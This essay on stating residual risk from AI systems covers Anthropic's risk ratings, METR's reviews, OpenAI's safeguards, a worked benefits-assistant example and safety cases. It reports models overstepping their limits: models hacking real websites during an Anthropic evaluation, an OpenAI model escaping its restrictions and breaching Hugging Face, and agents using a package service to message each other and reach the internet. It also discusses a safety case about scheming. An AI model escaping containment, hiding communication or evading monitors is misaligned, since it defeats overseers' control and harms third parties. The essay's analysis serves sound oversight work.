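| Type of misalignment | Probability that it exists | Harm if it exists | Share of harm not prevented |
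|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low, combined with harm | Low, combined with probability | Low |

To multiply verbal ratings, a reader has to guess what probabilities they stand for. Anthropic considers unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely", and thinks that people are "somewhat likely" to prevent the resulting harm. In the US intelligence guidelines, "very unlikely" means 5–20% and "likely" means 55–80%. If Anthropic used the words that way, the chance of failing to prevent the harm would be 20–45%, and the product of the first and third factors for this type of misalignment would be between 1% (0.05 × 0.20) and 9% (0.20 × 0.45). Anthropic may well have meant much smaller probabilities. The missing middle factor could also make the risk tiny,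 but the ratings alone don't establish that.

The ratings are still useful because they show which parts of the argument Anthropic trusts least, and a critic can challenge those parts one at a time. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts the formula but doubts that anyone can measure its terms. He also notes that Anthropic separately rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low. Since the total is a sum, it can't be lower than that part, so it couldn't be "very low". Anthropic thought that its arguments about naturally occurring misalignment supported "very low", but it chose "low" because of its uncertainty, which is the same correction that Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg make with a formula.

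Much of the argument depends on the claim that the models are bad at hiding what they do. If that is true, months of monitoring without signs of severe misalignment are good evidence that there is none. If it is false, several other claims also fail, and these correlated errors widen the range, as in the blackout example.

Mowshowitz gives another reason to doubt the monitoring. In one of Anthropic's evaluations, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three of those cases. Anthropic discovered this only in a later review, prompted by a security incident at OpenAI. If the review found every case, the rate is about 1 in 47,000, with a 95% upper confidence bound of 1 in 18,000. So a company can give a failure rate for events that might lead to a catastrophe, even though it cannot give one for the catastrophe itself.

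A safeguard can also be missing without anyone accounting for it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on 133 million chats with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. As a hypothetical example, if a filter misses 1% of the dangerous requests it checks and doesn't run on 1% of traffic, about 2% of dangerous requests get through, assuming they are equally common in all traffic. Testing the filter more carefully would not reveal that some traffic bypasses it.

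### METR's review of the rating

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low, as their best guess. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

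The rating is unlikely to hold for long because it depends on limited capabilities, which limit the harm that a misaligned model could do. If the next model could do ten times as much harm and the other two factors in Anthropic's formula stayed the same, the risk would be ten times as high. METR's review gives little reason to expect the safeguards to make up the difference. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

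METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Suppose a method gives a result of "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low, and 70% of the time when it is high. Someone who was 80% sure beforehand that the risk was low would be only 84% sure after seeing a "low" result, because the method would probably have given the same result if the risk were high.

If Anthropic had given a number instead of calling the risk "low", it would have had to specify how much risk it meant, and METR could have said which upper bound the evidence supported. As it was, METR could agree with the word while finding the argument for it inadequate. But METR mainly criticized the evidence. A figure such as 0.01% based on the same evidence would have had the same weakness, and readers might have trusted it too much.

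METR describes its review as relatively lightweight, and the review relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

METR has had similar doubts about other ratings. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from AI speeding up research was "very low". METR's review of the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), again agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning. An unclear threshold is a serious problem if companies are to rely on capability thresholds instead of risk estimates,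 as the compromise on risk limits proposes.

METR had much more access for its work on automated research. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, so the public got a qualitative second opinion without much of the best evidence. Where a company has good reasons for secrecy, a regulator may have to see the evidence and question the reviewers privately.

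### OpenAI describes its safeguards

OpenAI also states its acceptance criterion in words rather than numbers. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model with a "High" dangerous capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. That phrase doesn't specify how much risk may remain. An internal group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders decide whether to accept the recommendation.

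In July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped its restrictions during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI is now rewriting its safety framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs. The company therefore knows roughly what the safeguard costs, but without an estimate of how much risk it removes, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI is spending too much or too little on it.

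OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, explains how the company combines layers of protection. The Japanese news article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes four: training the model to behave as intended, restricting what it can reach, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on restrictions and monitoring because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. Once employees use a model for ordinary work, the model can reach the internet and the company's source code, so OpenAI depends more on the model's own behaviour.

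These layers may not fail independently, as the July escape shows. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet, but they got around both barriers through the same internal service, which stored software packages. They used it to leave each other messages and to get online.

The article gives OpenAI's response times but no failure rates. On 20 September, an agent in training used a flaw in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the run. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers. It can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The faster shutdown would have made little difference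 in September if most of the delay came from deciding to give the order.

OpenAI could produce a failure rate from one part of its programme, in which teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of the research environment. If it published the numbers of attempts and escapes, other analysts could use the result as one step in a risk model, as the blackout example does with the failure rate of the safeguards. The result would apply only to attackers no more capable than the models tested, so OpenAI would have to repeat the test for each stronger model.

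## A residual risk statement worked through

Nobody can observe a yearly rate of AI catastrophes, but the benefits agency can observe how often its assistant gives bad advice, so it can publish a full statement of the residual risk. Suppose it does so for version 4.3, which replaced the version that wrongly refused 6 people in 5,000 conversations. Advisers now also check the assistant's advice afterwards. (The figures are again invented.)

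| Part | What the agency states |
|---|---|
| System | Version 4.3, with the language model, prompt, eligibility calculator and checking program in use on 1 October 2026 |
| Operating domain | Adults asking in English about carer's and housing benefits, in about 2 million conversations a year |
| Failure | Serious wrong advice: a false statement or an omission that would cost a claimant at least €100, or make them miss a deadline, if they relied on it |
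| Sampling | The agency drew 6,000 conversations at random from October 2026. Two advisers read each one, and a third settled disagreements |
| Result before staff review | 3 failures, or 0.05%, which is about 1,000 a year. The 95% upper confidence bound is about 0.13%, or 2,600 a year |
| Staff review | Within two working days, an adviser checks a summary of each conversation and tells the claimant about any mistake. Advisers caught 40 of 50 planted errors, or 80%. The 95% lower confidence bound is about 68% |
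| Residual risk | About 200 uncorrected failures a year. The upper figure is about 830, with a joint confidence of at least 90% |
| Severity | A claimant who never applies because of a failure loses €900 on average |
| Acceptance criterion | The upper figure must not exceed 1,000 uncorrected failures a year. The agency set this limit on 1 September 2026, and the system meets it |
| Expiry | 31 May 2027, or as soon as the agency changes any part of the system or parliament changes either benefit |

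The new limit is 0.05% of conversations, a tenth of the old one, but it applies only to mistakes that the advisers fail to correct. The definition of failure now also includes omissions, such as not telling a carer that she has to report her earnings, so the results for the two versions are not directly comparable.

### Where the 830 comes from

The best estimate multiplies the number of conversations by the failure rate and by the share of failures that the advisers miss:

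$$2{,}000{,}000\times0.0005\times(1-0.80)=200$$

For the upper figure, the agency might be tempted to take 20% of 2,600, which is 520. But that treats the 80% catch rate as exact, although it comes from only 50 planted errors. The true catch rate could plausibly be as low as 68%, which gives

$$2{,}000{,}000\times0.0013\times(1-0.68)\approx830$$

Each of the two bounds can be wrong in up to 5% of repeated tests. If these errors never coincide, which is the worst case, at least one bound is wrong in up to 10% of tests, so the joint confidence is at least 90%. This calculation, which Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) call the "sum of doubts" in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, doesn't require the errors to be independent. If the agency wanted 95% joint confidence, it could calculate each bound at 97.5%, and the upper figure would rise to about 985, only just within the limit.

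Planting more errors is the least time-consuming way to lower the upper figure. If the advisers caught 400 of 500 planted errors, the lower bound on the catch rate would be about 77% and the upper figure about 600. The agency could get a similar improvement by sampling 24,000 conversations instead of 6,000, if the failure rate stayed the same, but its advisers would need about 3,000 more hours of reading.

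### The same system in words

The agency could instead write: "We have tested the assistant thoroughly, and trained staff review its advice. The residual risk of serious wrong advice is low." Both statements describe the same system, but a regulator can check different things in each:

| What the regulator wants to know | From the words | From the figures |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agency test the assistant? | Yes, by asking for the records | Yes, by asking for the records |
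| How often does it fail? | No | Yes, by drawing another sample |
| Does the staff review work? | Only whether it takes place | Yes, by planting more errors |
| Does the system meet its limit? | No, because there is no limit | Yes |
| Does the claim still apply? | No | Yes, from the version and expiry date |
| Is the definition of failure right? | No, because there is no definition | Only by reading it and disagreeing |
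| Did the agency miss a hazard? | No | No |
| Do the controls fail together? | No | No |

If an inspector drew another 6,000 conversations and found 20 failures, that result would not contradict a risk rating of "low", but it would be strong evidence against the agency's figures. At a true failure rate of 0.13%, the chance of finding 20 or more is below 1 in 1,000.

### What the figures leave out

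The figures can't show whether the agency defined failure correctly. Under its €100 threshold, a claimant's loss of €90 does not count as a failure, although €90 may be a week's food for her family. The threshold is a judgement about which losses matter, and a larger sample would not improve it.

The advisers also find only the kind of failure they look for. Suppose the assistant saves conversations on the user's computer. A woman asks how her benefits would change if she left her husband, and he later reads the conversation. The advice was correct, so the agency records no failure, however many conversations it samples.

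The advisers may also catch fewer than 80% of failures, because the assistant writes the summaries they check. If it records the son's age wrongly, the summary repeats the wrong age and the advice looks right. The agency measured the 80% catch rate by planting 50 errors in the advice of summaries whose facts were correct, so the rate doesn't apply to this kind of mistake. If half of all failures come from wrongly recorded facts and the advisers catch none of those, about 600 uncorrected failures remain each year instead of 200. The upper figure becomes about 1,700, and the system no longer meets its limit.

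### Adding a safety case

A safety case can supply the missing arguments. Lee and colleagues describe its three elements: claims, which are true or false; evidence, such as test results; and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. The agency's main claim would be that the assistant leaves no more than 1,000 failures a year uncorrected. That depends on several smaller claims, each of which a critic can attack:

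| Claim | Possible evidence | Possible objection |
|---|---|---|
| The definition covers the losses that matter | Appeals, complaints and advice from a carers' charity | Small losses matter to poor families |
| The agency has found the main hazards | A hazard analysis and incident reports | Nobody asked a domestic abuse charity |
| Advisers catch the errors that really occur | Real past failures put through the review | The summaries repeat the assistant's errors |

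Safety engineers call such an objection a defeater. The agency has to answer it, change the system, or explain why the remaining doubt is acceptable. Here it could have the advisers read the conversation instead of the summary, then repeat the test with real failures.

A safety case also has to change with the system. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) proposes updating confidence in an argument while the system runs. The agency could plant a few errors every week and withdraw its statement before the expiry date if the catch rate fell too far.

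Outsiders can find gaps that the developer overlooked. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing unintended goals. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They found that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so they had to choose their own threshold, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. DeepMind had also listed possible objections without quantifying the remaining risks or explaining why they were acceptable.

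One step of DeepMind's argument was that a model would need the stealth of a top human expert to cause severe harm. The reviewers countered that a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024 without any stealth. They also wanted the safety case to include the conditions that would invalidate it, because developers are working to give models some of the abilities that the argument assumes they lack.

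The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing the case. It was unclear whether the company had used it to decide on deployment or only as research. The reviewers rated the strength of the evidence with words such as "moderate" and "weak", because numerical probabilities would have been too subjective. Even people who ask for quantified residual risk may therefore have to judge parts of an argument in words.

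### How confident can anyone be in a safety case?

The agency's joint confidence of 90% accounts only for chance in the two tests. Confidence in the safety case also has to cover doubts about the definition, the hazards and the controls, and it falls quickly as the number of claims grows. If seven claims must all be true and each independently has a 95% chance, the chance that they all are is only 70%. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, studied a seven-part fragment of an argument about cyberattacks. To be 95% confident in the whole fragment, they needed 99.3% confidence in every part:

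$$0.993^7\approx0.95$$

They thought it would be very hard to reach such confidence in judgements about the future, and a full safety case has many more parts.

This result may be too pessimistic because it assumes every part is a separate way for the argument to fail. Sometimes two parts support the same claim in different ways, as when a random sample and a search of complaints both suggest that failures are rare, and the second should then raise confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby developed the methods the study used, but they no longer recommend them for general use, partly because the result hardly depends on the argument's content. Their newer method accounts for how the parts are related. It still starts from experts' subjective probabilities, and they want people to check the logic and answer objections before calculating anything.

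In a 2016 review for NASA, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway found that the methods then available for such calculations could give implausible results, and that their inventors usually offered one plausible example instead of a controlled experiment. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that their new method avoids the problems in Graydon and Holloway's examples, but avoiding those problems doesn't show that the method gives accurate results in practice.

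The work may be manageable. In *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, Diemert and Weber (2026) estimate that scoring an argument with about 350 elements takes 13 to 26 hours, depending on the method. They assumed five minutes for each judgement about evidence and did not time anyone doing it. Five minutes would hardly be enough for the agency to decide whether its list of hazards was complete.

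Bloomfield and Rushby mention two disasters that show how both verbal and numerical descriptions of risk can mislead. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, people interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, and this contributed to the failure. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, engineers worried about how its seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the uncertainty. If the agency's advisers say that the summaries hide mistakes, the regulator should take that seriously even though the upper figure is below the limit.

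### When the rate decides approval

When a regulator approves or rejects systems by their failure rates, a provider benefits from lowering the reported rate, whether or not the change helps users. For example, the agency could raise the threshold for a serious loss from €100 to €1,000. If only one of the three failures in the sample met the new threshold, the estimate before staff review would fall from 1,000 a year to about 330, but claimants would be no better off.

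It could also choose an easier sample by leaving out conversations that users abandoned, on the grounds that many are incomplete. But a carer who is wrongly told that she doesn't qualify may well close the window. If abandoned conversations make up a fifth of the sample and include two of the three failures, leaving them out reduces the rate from 0.05% to about 0.02%.

The agency has a reason not to look hard for failures. Suppose more careful advisers would have found six failures in the same 6,000 conversations. The upper figure after staff review would then be about 1,260, and the assistant would fail, while an agency with careless advisers would get approval for an identical system.

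A dispute in Texas shows how hard it can be to judge a published rate. Pieces Technologies sold hospitals generative AI software that summarises patients' records, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000. The state's attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate and deceptive. Pieces settled in September 2024 without paying any money. It told HIPAA Journal that it had stated its rate accurately and that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing".

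According to Healthcare Dive, Pieces selected summaries at random, an AI model flagged those that might contain a severe hallucination, and a physician reviewed the flagged ones. The physician would not see any hallucination that the model missed. To support a rate below 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence, Pieces would also have needed a reliable way to recognise severe hallucinations and about 300,000 summaries without any.

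According to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*, the settlement requires Pieces to disclose in its advertising how it defines and calculates such figures. That would help a hospital interpret the rate. But the case, like California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, may also lead companies to avoid publishing numbers.

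### AI incidents in company filings

US companies listed on the stock market have to tell investors about important risks, but they seldom mention specific AI failures. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, matched 307 incidents from a public database to 21 companies and searched each company's main regulatory filings for the following 12 months:

| Strongest disclosure found | Incidents |
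|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 (1.3%) |
| Only a related legal consequence, such as a lawsuit | 3 (1.0%) |
| Only general language about a similar technology or harm | 278 (90.6%) |
| Nothing related | 22 (7.2%) |

Even the general language was often only loosely relevant, matching both the technology and the type of harm in just 84 of the 278 cases. The few specific disclosures mostly involved large financial effects or formal legal action, such as the roughly $478 million that General Motors reported in connection with its robotaxi company, Cruise.

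The study shows that the public can't use these filings to count AI failures. It does not show that the companies broke the law. Companies have to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and one harmful chatbot answer is rarely important to the finances of a company like Alphabet, which accounted for 86 of the incidents. For that reason, and because the incident database, like others, misses failures that never became public, the study is weak evidence about how companies would behave if they had to report failure rates.

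General warnings have become more common. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka et al., 2026) compared 1,901 incidents with companies' filings from before and after each one. Neither filing mentioned the type of risk involved for 68% of incidents in 2022, but that share fell to 26% in the first half of 2026. Yet the companies themselves reported only 33 of the incidents. When the earlier filing had mentioned the type of risk, the later one usually repeated the passage unchanged or revised it without adding anything about that risk.

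The filings also covered some harms much better than others. They mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as false information or security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest this is because companies disclose harms that could cost them money. Companies might leave wrongful refusals out of reports to investors for the same reason, since the claimants bear the loss.

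### Making honest figures worthwhile

The most direct remedy is to have someone other than the provider draw the sample. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues published good evidence for this in 2013, from an experiment in Gujarat, India. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much random assignment alone would achieve.

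For the benefits assistant, a national audit office could choose the conversations, define failure before seeing any results and pay the readers. It could also hide some known failures in the sample so that careless reading would not be rewarded. If the readers found only 15 of 20 hidden failures, they probably missed about a quarter of the real ones too, and the office could raise its estimate of the failure rate.

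Publishing the results may lead providers to improve their systems. Allmendinger and colleagues cite two examples. US mines had fewer injuries after their operators had to report safety records to investors, and AI companies narrowed the gaps in their face classifiers' error rates between groups of people after an independent audit published those gaps. The effect could be weaker for a chatbot, because misleading advice is harder to count than injuries or misclassified faces.

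Legal protection could make providers more willing to report failures. After a 2001 Danish law let air traffic controllers report mistakes confidentially and without punishment, reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900. Flying had not become more dangerous, so a regulator who treated the increase as a fall in safety would have penalised controllers for being honest. Some confidential reporting of AI incidents already exists. Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* describes a site run by MITRE, a US nonprofit, where companies can report attacks such as tampering with a model. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) includes near misses in incident reporting, which would let providers learn from mistakes that a reviewer caught in time.

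Company filings could also become more specific. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) define which AI incidents matter to investors, such as errors that require a company to compensate many customers. The proposal is based on the SEC's 2023 rule for cybersecurity incidents. It would produce better incident reports but would still not provide failure rates.

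Allmendinger and colleagues also want authorities to fine companies for harms to the public, because a harm that costs the company money is more likely to appear in its filings. But fines also give companies more reason not to find failures. A regulator could reduce that problem by penalising concealment more heavily than failures. If the agency's careful readers find and report six failures, the regulator could suspend approval until the agency fixes the assistant, without fining the agency for them. Claimants who lost money would still need compensation.
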